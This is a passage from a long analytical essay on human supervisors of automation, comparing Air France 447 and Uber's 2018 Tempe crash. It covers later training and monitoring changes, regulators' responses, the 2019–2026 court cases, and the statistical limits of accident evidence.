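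Green quotes "Automation complacency!" as the NTSB's own answer to why the operator looked away. The quote comes from Landsberg's personal statement, which the other two board members did not sign. Still, the board's formal findings support that explanation in more measured terms.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) had already offered a broader explanation of why operators get blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish, an anthropologist, argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

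Her argument starts from a mismatch between control and responsibility. Designers, managers and regulators shape what an automated system does, but their influence is distant and hard to see, while the operator is present, identifiable and often on video. People also tend to overestimate machines and underestimate humans. So when something goes wrong, the public and the press look first at the operator, even if the operator had limited control.

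Elish distinguished this from ordinary scapegoating because the system's structure can itself push blame towards the operator. Aviation standards treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then fails, only the pilot can count as having malfunctioned. Elish applied this to Air France 447, where she thought American news coverage had reduced many causes to the pilots' confusion.

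Uber's software had no such certification, but the pattern is similar. The NTSB's preliminary report stated that the self-driving system was operating normally and had recorded no faults. The system withheld emergency braking and relied on the operator to respond, as its designers intended, and only the operator had visibly departed from the plan.

Elish also described how the first headlines were about a self-driving car that had killed a pedestrian, but coverage began to focus on the operator after the release of video showing her looking down. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was unlikely to be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the backup driver. Elish thought it was reasonable to question whether the job should have existed in that form, given the known difficulty of sudden handovers.

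Her concept does not apply to every automated system. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that delivered massive overdoses in the 1980s. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that it had malfunctioned, and the manufacturer took the blame. In her account, operators are more likely to be blamed when they had some information about the failure but were poorly placed to act on it.

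The best reply is that the Tempe operator was well placed to act in the last few seconds, so "limited control" is a poor description of her position. She had a clear line of sight to Herzberg from the first radar detection until the impact. She had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and, unlike the pilots of flight 447, needed only to see the hazard and brake. She also knew that Uber prohibited phone use. Elish relied on the preliminary report and early news coverage, which mentioned the streaming, but the detailed analysis of the operator's glances and sight line came later.

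The final report also criticised Uber, the way its software handled pedestrians, and the software's braking rules, so the investigation did not protect the technology.

Elish's argument fits the months before the crash better. The operator could control the car at any moment, but she had no say over whether she worked alone, whether Volvo's brakes stayed on or whether anyone reviewed the recordings. Uber decided all of these, and each affected how likely a lapse was and how much harm it could do. The argument is also more about public and legal blame than about safety investigators' findings. It fits the legal response more closely, since prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber.

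## How the backup role was changed after the reports

The BEA addressed 41 recommendations to aviation authorities, and the NTSB addressed six to road regulators, an association of state officials and Uber. Neither agency can enforce its recommendations. Eighteen of the BEA's concern flight recorders, search and rescue, or air traffic control, and most of the others concern pilot training and cockpit displays.

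The changes made after the reports were meant to prepare the human backup better, keep them attentive, give them better information, or make the system depend on them less. Confirming that an organisation made a change is usually easy, but finding evidence that people now catch more failures because of it is much harder.

### Preparing pilots for surprise

In summer 2009, long before the wreck was found, Air France gave its Airbus crews an extra simulator session on unreliable airspeed. They practised the emergency manoeuvre in cruise as well as on take-off, flew at high altitude in alternate law, and approached a stall until the warning sounded. In September, Airbus recommended that airlines add a similar high-altitude session to their next round of recurrent training.

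This closed a gap, since the crew of flight 447 had practised the fault only at low altitude. But pilots in such a session know what is coming. The BEA found that simulator exercises were repetitive and familiar to crews, so they could not test how pilots reacted to the unexpected. It asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to add surprise to training scenarios and to make simulators reproduce abnormal situations more faithfully. It also called for regular, compulsory practice in hand-flying near a stall, including at high altitude, and exercises in every version of the flight-control laws.

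Surprise is hard to include in training because crews tell each other about the scenarios, which soon stop being new. In the experiment by Casner and colleagues, pilots performed worse when an event surprised them. This supports the BEA's diagnosis, but it doesn't show that practising with some surprises prepares a pilot for a different one.

By July 2012 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had also prepared non-binding guidance on stall training, which called for realistic scenarios and practice in being startled. Since March 2019, US regulations have required airline pilots to practise hand-flying without reliable airspeed readings and recovering from a full stall. European rules also require training in recovering from a loss of control.

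EASA also re-examined the assumption behind the original design. Its test pilots tried flying with several blocked probes in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the severity grade of "major". This is weak evidence about an airline crew at night, since test pilots are unusually skilled and knew which fault they were evaluating. The BEA recommended that EASA require analysis of how crews had behaved in incidents on real flights. Such analysis could have revealed before 2009 that crews were not using the airspeed procedure.

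Since March 2010, Air France has required captains to name the copilot who takes charge while they rest. That copilot sits on the left and monitors while the other flies. On flight 447, the captain had only implied that the less experienced copilot, who was also flying the aircraft, was in charge. The new rule removes that ambiguity and leaves the person in charge free to watch the flight path. It might not have been enough that night, because the copilot who wasn't flying noticed the climb but then turned back to the failure.

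### Keeping the person attentive

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the Tempe crash and resumed them on 20 December 2018. According to the NTSB, each car now carried two "mission specialists". The one in the driver's seat only watched the road and took over in emergencies, while the other recorded events and acted as a second observer. Uber had previously allowed ten hours of driving, but now limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two.

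A new camera system tracked where the driver was looking. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Managers no longer had to rely on a colleague's complaint to learn that a driver had stopped watching the road.

The chime alone might have prevented the Tempe crash, depending on how soon it sounded. The operator began her last glance down about 6 seconds before impact, and full braking had to begin about 1.3 seconds before impact to stop the car in time. A chime three seconds into that glance would have left her 1.7 seconds to look up, see Herzberg and brake, which may have been just enough. A chime after four seconds would have left her only 0.7 seconds.

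The earlier chimes might have mattered more. In the last three minutes, the operator looked down seven times for at least three seconds each, so the system would probably have sounded repeatedly and alerted her supervisor. But it would have missed most of her 23 glances because they were shorter than three seconds.

The NTSB has since examined the problem of short glances in ordinary cars that steer and control their own speed but need a driver to supervise them. These drivers have much the same job as Uber's operators, with less training and no supervisor. Many of these cars check whether drivers are paying attention by monitoring how they handle the steering wheel, a method that the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* calls inadequate.

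In 2026, after two crashes involving Ford cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia, the NTSB recommended that the US road safety agency NHTSA require better driver monitoring in new cars of this kind. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, calls for monitoring that warns drivers when their short glances away add up over a long period, and that can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

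The NTSB concluded only that Uber's measures "begin" to address the failings in oversight. It based this on the measures' design, because Uber had by then been testing for less than a year, on a single short loop.

### Better information for the crew

Six of the BEA's recommendations deal with what the cockpit tells the pilots. It asked EASA, and in the first case also the FAA, to look into:

- an angle-of-attack indicator that pilots can read directly
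- a dedicated visual signal to accompany the spoken stall warning
- a specific message when the computers detect a fault such as blocked probes
- flight directors that return only after a pilot re-engages them
- flight directors that disappear or give correct guidance during a stall warning
- the conditions in which the stall warning works at very low measured speeds

The fourth would have been a simple fix for one of the clearest traps on flight 447, the green bars coming back by themselves with a new target. The BEA argued that having to switch them back on would also prompt pilots to check the bars' target.

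The stall warning is harder to fix. The 60-knot rule switches it off to prevent false alarms. Without that rule, the warning might sound when it should not, and crews already tended to disbelieve it.

All six recommendations are for the regulators to study, review or evaluate something. None directly requires a change to a cockpit, so a regulator could comply fully without changing any display. The BEA's list of changes made by July 2012 included new probes and new training, but nothing on flight directors, stall warnings or angle-of-attack displays. This is partly because five of the six recommendations were new that month.

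The BEA also wanted recorders to store the position of the flight director bars and the data shown on the right-hand display, and a camera to film the instrument panel. These changes would let investigators establish what the pilots had been looking at, which they had to reconstruct for flight 447, but would not help a crew in trouble.

Uber gave its operators an earlier warning by leaving Volvo's own safety system switched on. In Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, that system's warning came more than two seconds before the warning from Uber's software.

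### Making the system need the person less

The most direct remedy after flight 447 was to stop the probes from icing up. Air France had been replacing its older Thales probes with a newer model that was supposed to solve the problem, and it finished by 11 June 2009, ten days after the accident. EASA then banned the older model from the A330 and A340 and allowed only one of the newer ones per aircraft. By 7 August, Air France had fitted probes from another maker, Goodrich, in two of the three positions, and it later chose to replace the third as well.

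EASA also tightened the test standard for probes in October 2009. In March 2011 it proposed that probes on new aircraft types must work normally in ice crystals and mixtures of crystals and water droplets, and it applied similar conditions to new designs while the rule was pending. These requirements extended probe design to the conditions that probably caused the fault. The limits of those conditions remained uncertain, though, because in 2011 EASA was still commissioning research into what high-altitude clouds contain.

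One change instead required crews to fly by hand for longer. In December 2010, EASA instructed crews who had lost their airspeed readings not to reconnect the autopilot until the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds, because the aircraft might otherwise pitch violently. On flight 447, all three speeds were correct again after about a minute, so under this rule even a crew that did everything right would have had to fly by hand for about a minute and a half.

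Uber changed its software more thoroughly. The software could now predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber gradually shortened the one-second delay before emergency braking and then removed it. The car would also brake to lessen a crash it could not avoid. Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.

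The NTSB did not calculate what the new braking rules would have done in Tempe if the software had still recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Assuming that the limit on deceleration stayed at 7 metres per second squared, braking would have reached it in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. By then the car would have slowed to 18.1 metres per second, with 15.7 metres left to the point of impact:

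√(18.1² − 2 × 7 × 15.7) ≈ 10.4 metres per second

That is about 23 mph, compared with 39 in the actual crash and about 35 if Uber had kept the slower build-up. The new rules would have made the crash less severe, but only earlier recognition, Volvo's stronger brakes or an attentive operator could have prevented it.

Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and confined testing to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. The table compares the effect of the lower speed with that of the faster braking, using the same limit on deceleration.

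| Speed | Build-up of braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | Old limit | 42 metres |
| 45 mph | New limit | 32 metres |
| 25 mph | New limit | 11 metres |

The lower speed shortened the stopping distance about twice as much as the faster build-up did. Uber reported that removing the delay, which it had added to avoid hard braking for false alarms, had not caused more such braking. Because of the lower speed, however, it had tested this only up to 25 mph.

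Another way to rely less on the supervisor is to prevent the automation from running where it was not designed to work. The NTSB recommended this to carmakers after a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to the US Senate, the board's chairman, Sumwalt (2019), said that five manufacturers had described steps they were taking. Tesla replied that such limits did not apply to a system like its own because the driver decides where to use it, an answer that puts the whole burden back on the driver.

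### How the authorities answered the NTSB

The NTSB (2019) sent out its recommendations from the Tempe investigation in letters that December. The table shows their status in April 2026.

| Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Make developers submit a safety self-assessment if they test on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| NHTSA | Evaluate these reports, including plans for monitoring operators | Open, unacceptable response |
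| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators | Open, awaiting response |
| Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both Arizona measures | Closed December 2020 |
| Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed April 2024 |

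In a letter of 6 March 2020, NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports compulsory. It argued that developers had not agreed on how to judge such information, and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to make testing open and safe. It promised to reconsider once there was more consensus. It also asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable, but the board did not.

NHTSA had a point, because the NTSB acknowledged that there was no standard measure of how well these systems perceive their surroundings. But officials can check, without such a measure, whether a company monitors its operators' attention and how many people it puts in each car. The voluntary approach had also produced few reports. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone.

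State rules also varied. Sumwalt counted 21 states with no rules on testing automated vehicles. He stressed that having rules did not make a state's oversight thorough, since Arizona was among the 29 states that had them. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and in October 2018 he set up an institute to research automated vehicles and advise on policy. The state still had no process for approving tests on safety grounds when the NTSB finished its investigation.

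The NTSB closes recommendations that no longer apply, so a closed recommendation has not necessarily been fulfilled. Uber had expected to need four to five years to build its safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks, but it sold its self-driving unit to another developer before that time was up.

Industry standards left a similar gap. The SAE guidelines on training and overseeing test drivers also advise starting on simple routes and moving gradually to harder ones, but the guidelines are voluntary. A newer standard, UL 4600, calls for developers to make a reasoned case that their system is safe, but it is meant mainly for finished vehicles that need no supervision. The NTSB did not expect it to give comprehensive guidance on testing. In April 2026 the board still found no federal requirement to manage the risks of such tests.

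### One pilot in cruise

Uber went back to two people, but aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting a single pilot fly a large airliner during parts of the cruise while the other rests. According to EASA, current European rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet in commercial service and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

EASA commissioned research, including simulator experiments, on having only one pilot at the controls during cruise. The research concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that this is as safe as having two. EASA lists the main concerns as a pilot becoming incapacitated, fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks and the need for toilet breaks. *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (AIN, 2025) reported the result in June. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations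 Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. EASA wants any new cockpit technology to be proven first on flights with two pilots.

Flight 447 illustrates two of these concerns. The captain had left the cockpit only about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected and returned 97 seconds after it did, when the aircraft was already deeply stalled. A lone pilot would have had no help during those 97 seconds, and a colleague in deep sleep might take longer to arrive. Also, the pilot who noticed the climb was the one not flying. But two pilots did not prevent the crash, so a cockpit that handled the fault automatically could conceivably be safer than one with a second pilot.

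Unions reject the idea outright. The International Transport Workers' Federation joined a pilots' campaign against it in a press release of 6 December 2026, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. One of the federation's leaders said that "one pilot means no backup". The unions have jobs at stake, but EASA's findings support their concern about losing the second pilot's checks.

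Experience with smaller aircraft suggests that when permission depends on conditions, those conditions may not be followed. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew an authorisation for single pilots to fly certain Cessna Citation jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the former rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).

### Cars with nobody at the wheel

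Driverless taxis have no human backup in the car. They rely on stopping safely when something goes wrong and on staff who can help remotely. Arizona's March 2018 order already covered stopping safely, and California's rules for cars without an operator, adopted the following month, also require continuous remote monitoring.

This arrangement avoids having a bored operator look at a phone. But a car stops by itself only if it detects that something is wrong, and Uber's software recorded no fault in Tempe while it mispredicted Herzberg's path. A remote employee who waits for an alert from the car would not be alerted to such an error.

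If such a car reached a stretch of freeway closed for construction and its software did not treat the closure as a reason to stop, the car would drive on without sending a request for help. Only an employee who was already watching could intervene. That employee would have the same monitoring task as Uber's operator, but would do it remotely.

Some test vehicles have no steering wheel, so nobody on board can take over the driving. According to the NTSB, these vehicles typically need an exemption from NHTSA to use public roads, and may then use them only for testing. An ordinary car converted to drive itself typically needs no exemption, though the state may have to approve it.

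When a vehicle has nobody on board, its developer has to plan for special situations in advance. School buses are one example, and the NTSB recommended that NHTSA check how well developers' safety self-assessments deal with them. In April 2026 the NTSB classed NHTSA's response to that recommendation as unacceptable too.

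## Courts and prosecutors on who was responsible, 2019 to 2026

Prosecutors and courts, not safety investigators, decide who is legally responsible for an accident. An Arizona court convicted only the vehicle operator in the Uber case, while a French appeal court convicted only the airline and the aircraft manufacturer in the Air France case. Both companies announced further appeals.

### Why Uber faced no charge

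Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family soon after the crash, Fortune (2019) reported, so that claim never went to trial.

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest in the criminal case because it had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the case therefore went to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a short letter on 4 March 2019, Yavapai's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons (Polk 2019).

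Polk thought the crash video probably did not accurately show what had happened. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", and returned the case to Maricopa County for a decision on other charges.

She wrote eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's missing safety plan and unwatched recordings. Her decision was also awkward to revisit. She had returned the case to Maricopa's prosecutors because Uber was no longer a suspect, which removed their conflict of interest. If they had wanted to charge the company after reading the NTSB's report, the conflict would have returned.

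### The charge against the operator

In August 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. For that charge, prosecutors must show a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation, and that the death would not have happened without the defendant's conduct.

Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's braking system probably also meets that test of causation, given Volvo's simulations. The case against Vasquez therefore depended heavily on how far her conduct fell below the expected standard.

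In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Rafaela Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. They argued that the jurors had compared her with the driver of an ordinary car but should have compared her with another person monitoring an automated one. They also said the jurors had heard nothing about automation complacency, the removal of the second operator or the NTSB's report.

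According to the motion, Uber had told its operators that Volvo's emergency braking was always on. If so, Vasquez believed she had a backup of her own. The motion also cites an Uber employee who called the police after the crash. He said the maker of the steering system had required an alert for operators who took their hands off the wheel, and that Uber had built the alert and then removed it. These are the defence's claims, and they were never tested at trial.

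Kratter and Morrison took the complacency argument too far when they reasoned that distraction cannot be a gross deviation from reasonable care if it is a typical effect of monitoring automation. Typical behaviour can still be unreasonable. A court can find a speeding driver negligent even though many drivers speed. The research makes Vasquez's lapse easier to understand and strengthens the case against Uber, but it does not settle whether she was negligent.

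### The detective's reaction time

The lawyers' argument about the police evidence was stronger. A detective told the grand jury that an average driver could have stopped in time, and that he always used the slowest published reaction time to include as many people as possible. In his report that time was 1.25 seconds, but according to the motion, he based his conclusion on 0.5 seconds.

He had estimated that a driver would notice Herzberg from 143 feet away. At 43.5 mph the car travelled 63.8 feet per second, and it needed 68.5 feet to brake to a stop. The total stopping distances are:

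0.5 seconds: 63.8 × 0.5 + 68.5 ≈ 100 feet

1.25 seconds: 63.8 × 1.25 + 68.5 ≈ 148 feet

The slower driver would have needed about 5 more feet to stop in time. According to the detective's own report, this driver would have hit Herzberg at 12 mph, but the grand jury did not hear that.

The lawyers also complained that the detective had ignored the NTSB's starting point of 243 feet, which they said would have led to a completely different conclusion. It would have changed the conclusion, but against their client, because even the slower driver would have stopped with about 95 feet to spare. The NTSB measured from where the car left the curve, while the detective measured from where he thought an average driver would notice the pedestrian in the dark. Whether a careful driver would have stopped depends mostly on how soon after the curve that driver would have noticed her.

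### Two phones

Prosecutors argued that Vasquez had been watching a television talent show, *The Voice*, on her phone. Her lawyers agreed that the show was playing but said she was only listening to it, which Uber allowed. In their account, her personal phone streamed the show from the passenger seat, while her work phone, which did not have the streaming app, lay by her right knee, where the video shows her looking. They said Uber required operators to follow messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and to answer promptly.

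The video supports part of this, if the lawyers describe it correctly. They say Vasquez put a black phone down by her knee at the start of the shift and, after the crash, picked up a gold one from what appears to be the passenger seat. Their description conflicts with the NTSB's finding that her personal phone was at the bottom of the console. But the lawyers also wrote that police software could not detect Slack messages at the time, so they had no record of her reading any. Vasquez had also given the NTSB a different explanation, that she was attending to Uber's tablet.

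*Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022), a letter to the prosecutors, recounts a detective's testimony that the Uber operator looked down at least 166 times, sometimes smiling or laughing. She could have been watching a show or only listening to one. The letter also quotes the prosecutors' reply to a defence motion, in which they called the defence's version an "alternative account of the events" that she could present at trial and said they did not have to give a grand jury every theory that might clear her.

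The lawyers' account would shift much of the responsibility to Uber, because the company would have required the distraction, but it would not clear Vasquez completely. The lawyers said Uber let operators look away for up to five seconds at a time for their tasks. Vasquez's last glance lasted about that long, but an earlier one on the same road lasted 26.5 seconds. The account is also hard to reconcile with the lawyers' complacency argument, since an operator who looks down to read required messages has not simply stopped paying attention to her job.

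### The plea

No jury decided between these accounts. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses, and left open whether the offence would ultimately count as a felony or a misdemeanour.

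In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant caused a death. The plea therefore established that Vasquez had created a serious risk, but not that she was legally responsible for Herzberg's death. It also did not settle whether Uber was responsible. The operator was still the only person or company convicted, much as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict.

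### The acquittal of Air France and Airbus

The French case took far longer. According to a timeline from the Paris Court of Appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), investigating judges dismissed it on 29 August 2019. On 12 May 2021 a chamber of the appeal court sent Air France and Airbus to trial for involuntary manslaughter. The trial lasted nine weeks in late 2022. Even the prosecutors argued that a conviction was "impossible", according to the aviation magazine Airways.

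The trial court acquitted Air France and Airbus on 17 April 2023, though it found both negligent. Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) reports four negligent acts by Airbus. The manufacturer had not ordered the replacement of the type of probe involved in earlier incidents, and had failed to see the wider pattern in airlines' reports. The cockpit display gave pilots less detail about the fault than the aircraft sent to engineers on the ground. The fourth act, according to Firstpost's *France*, was withholding information from airlines. Press reports differ on whether the court found one or two negligent acts by Air France, but agree that the problem was how the airline had warned its pilots about the probes.

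The acquittal depended on causation. The judge, Sylvie Daunis, said, "A probable causal link isn't sufficient to characterize an offense." She held that both companies were still responsible for the damage under civil law, and scheduled a hearing on outstanding claims. Insurance Journal also reported some settlements for undisclosed sums.

### The convictions of May 2026

The public prosecutor's office appealed ten days after the acquittal. The second trial ran from 29 September to 27 November 2025, and this time the prosecutors asked for convictions. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros, a combined total of less than 2,000 euros for each person killed.

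The Cour d'appel de Paris, in *Les fautes retenues* (2026), a summary of the faults it had found, listed four by Airbus:

- Airbus did not add a message to the central warning screen giving the cause of the failure, although earlier incidents had already involved all three probes.
- It did not introduce a stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It kept the failure graded "major" when it should have been "hazardous", the next grade up. The higher grade would have allowed regulators to order changes in procedures and training, or to ground the aircraft.
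- It was slow to inform airlines about the risk, which delayed decisions about training.

The court found Air France at fault because its training for the situation the crew faced was missing or unsuitable, and because it made poor use of its crews' reports of icing incidents in 2008 and 2009.

Unlike the trial court, the appeal judges did not list the failure to replace the probes as a separate fault. They mainly faulted Airbus and Air France for how they had prepared the human backup, focusing on what the companies should have told pilots and trained them to do once the probes iced up.

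The judges held that each fault had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to the situation that made the deaths possible. They rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the accident. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the trial court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). AFP also reports that the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash.

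Vasquez's lawyers had similarly argued in Arizona that her lapse was a predictable result of her employer's decisions. The French judges accepted this reasoning for two pilots after a full trial, but Vasquez's plea ended her case before a jury could consider it.

### The replies and the further appeals

In a press release the same day (*AF447 Flight*, 2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Airbus pointed out that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' earlier positions, but did not mention that prosecutors had sought a conviction at the second trial. Air France also said it would appeal, and noted that its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice" (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026).

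The Court of Cassation decides whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly, without re-examining the facts. It can uphold the conviction, annul it or order another trial. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that a third hearing of all the evidence was possible (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026).

The pilots' union SNPL welcomed the judgment as confirmation that isolated human error could not explain the accident. Some relatives wanted more, including Nelson Faria Marinho, who heads a Brazilian victims' association and told AP that he wanted the executives of the time in prison. Convicting them would have required stronger evidence. Under French law since 2000, individuals who caused a death only indirectly are guilty only if their fault was serious or deliberate, while ordinary negligence is enough to convict a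 company.

### How a verdict and a safety finding can both be right

The BEA investigated the accident to help prevent similar ones. It had to examine the pilots' actions closely because future pilots can be trained differently. The courts had to decide whether two companies had committed a crime. The pilots had died and could not be tried, so the fact that no court convicted them does not mean they flew well.

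The BEA could also write that ice crystals had "probably" blocked the probes, and leave open five explanations for why the pilot kept pulling back on the stick. A criminal court must acquit if it has doubts about an element of the offence. The BEA's listing of poor training as a contributing factor in 2012 is therefore consistent with a court's acquittal of the airline in 2023.

Causation is the harder question, because the two French courts considered similar negligence and reached different conclusions. If better training would have saved nine crews out of ten in this situation, it is very likely, but not certain, that it would have saved this one. The lack of training would still certainly have reduced the crew's chances. Daunis seems to have required near certainty about the outcome. The appeal judges asked whether the faults had certainly helped to create the dangerous situation, which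 is easier to prove. The Court of Cassation may have to decide whether that is enough.

### Where the judgment and the BEA disagree

The BEA's crash report had described most of the problems cited in the judgment, though not as faults. Reuters exaggerated the difference when it described a "gulf" between a report mainly about the pilots and the wider chain of causes in the judgment.

| The court's finding | The BEA's closest finding |
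|---|---|
| Airbus: no message giving the cause | The screen listed only the consequences of the failure |
| Airbus: no stall recovery procedure | The crew never identified the stall |
| Airbus: failure graded too low | The crew did not behave as the grade assumed, and confirming it needed more evidence |
| Airbus: slow to inform airlines | Airbus and Air France concentrated on the probes and thought the risk was under control |
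| Air France: missing or unsuitable training | The pilots had no high-altitude training in manual flying or the airspeed procedure |
| Air France: poor use of crews' reports | Nobody noticed that crews were not using the procedure |

The second row contains the clearest conflict. The court held that a stall recovery procedure would have enabled the crew to react correctly, and cited experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. The court mentioned this alongside an angle of attack of 41.5 degrees, so it apparently meant 35,000 feet during the descent, just after the captain returned. According to the BEA, the chance of recovery was by then remote at best.

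A procedure also helps pilots only if they know they need it. This crew never mentioned the stall warning, and they had not used the procedure for the fault they did recognise. The court could reply that training in the new procedure would have made a stall easier to recognise, which is plausible but hard to call "certain".

Similarly, the missing message might have led this crew to the right checklist, but the 13 earlier crews the BEA studied had kept control, apparently without using that checklist.

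The BEA and the court also differ on the severity grade. The BEA did not say that "major" was wrong, and EASA's test pilots later confirmed that grade. The court thought Airbus should have raised it before the accident. Air France's earlier incident reports partly support both views, because most mentioned a stall warning but every flight had landed safely.

The court's phrase "solely and entirely responsible" is its sharpest disagreement with the BEA, which included the crew's actions in five of the six events that led to the crash. As a statement about causes, the phrase is also hard to reconcile with the court's own summary, in which each fault only "contributed" to the situation. It makes more sense as a judgment about who must answer for the deaths. Analysts quoted by Insurance Journal did not expect the ruling to change how regulators see the accident.

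## What the two investigations can and cannot show about human backups

A designer who wants to rely on a human supervisor needs to know how often a person in the same position would fail. Two accidents are too few to establish that rate, and neither the courts nor the safety investigators had to work it out. We can learn more from the accidents about the kind of failure each supervisor faced.

### How new each failure was

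Describing both accidents as failures to catch something novel could be misleading, so the table shows what each supervisor had to work with and to whom the event was new.

| | Flight 447 | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Alarm when the autopilot disconnected, but no message giving the cause | None until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Time to act | Roughly the first minute | 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive driver |
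| Information | Airspeeds wrong for up to about a minute; nose angle and thrust correct | Clear view of a lit road; tablet showing the route and the car's movement |
| Practice at the task | Airspeed exercise at low altitude only; no hand-flying in cruise | Ordinary driving, drills with dummy pedestrians, 73 laps of the route |
| Other safeguards | Second pilot present; stall protection lost; captain resting | Volvo's braking off; second operator removed; video rarely checked |
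| New to the software? | No | Partly |
| New to the supervisor? | Largely | No |
| New to the organisation? | No | No |

On flight 447, the computers had a check for blocked probes, and Airbus and Air France knew about earlier incidents. The situation was new only to the pilots, because the fault looked very different from their low-altitude exercise and they had to recognise it as the same problem.

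In Tempe, the situation was novel only for the software, which was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Both the operators and the company knew that people crossed this way.

The description is therefore half right about flight 447 and wrong about Tempe. Both organisations knew of the hazard and relied on a person to deal with it without checking that the person would. Neither accident therefore tests whether people can catch a failure that nobody foresaw.

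### What accident reports leave out

When a human backup works, there is usually no accident to investigate. A person will therefore appear to have failed in nearly every report on an accident of this kind, whether supervisors miss one automation failure in two or one in a million.

The BEA's report shows how much the choice of cases can determine the conclusion. One chapter reviews earlier accidents. A Boeing 757 operated by Birgenair crashed in 1996 after something, probably insects, had blocked a pitot probe, and the pilots never focused on the rising nose or the other speed displays. Another 757, operated by Aeroperu, hit the sea that October because maintenance workers had left tape over its static pressure sensors. In five more accidents, crews lost control in a stall. Someone who read only this chapter would conclude that crews cannot cope with false readings or stalls.

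Another chapter points the other way. It compares what crews reported after seventeen events similar to flight 447, and every one of those aircraft survived. Suppose that each event had the same chance p of ending in the loss of the aircraft, and that the events were independent. The chance of seventeen safe outcomes in a row is then (1 − p)¹⁷. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

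(1 − p)¹⁷ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16

If more than about 16% of such events ended in a crash, seventeen safe flights in a row would occur less than one time in twenty. This is weak reassurance, because even a backup that lost one aircraft in ten would produce seventeen safe flights about one time in six.

The calculation also assumes a random sample, but this sample could include only events that the crews survived, because the investigators relied on the crews' own reports and statements. Even if half of all such events had ended in a crash, all seventeen accounts would still have come from surviving crews.

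The BEA's main sample, of thirteen events, has a similar weakness. The BEA chose them because it had recorded data, maintenance messages and crew reports for each, and it left out several known events for lack of information. One of the events left out, on a TAM flight in 2003, was the one that most resembled flight 447 in its first seconds. Both pilots pulled back on the controls, and the forces on board swung between nearly twice normal gravity and slightly below zero.

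A better estimate starts from the losses, because crashes are always noticed and their number is much more certain than the number of safe events. The two samples share two events, so together they contain 28 different ones. Adding the TAM flight and flight 447 makes 30 events with one loss, or about 3%. The true proportion is probably lower, because crews did not report every event and Air France found six more in its own flight data after the accident. The estimate is still rough, and one more crash would have doubled it.

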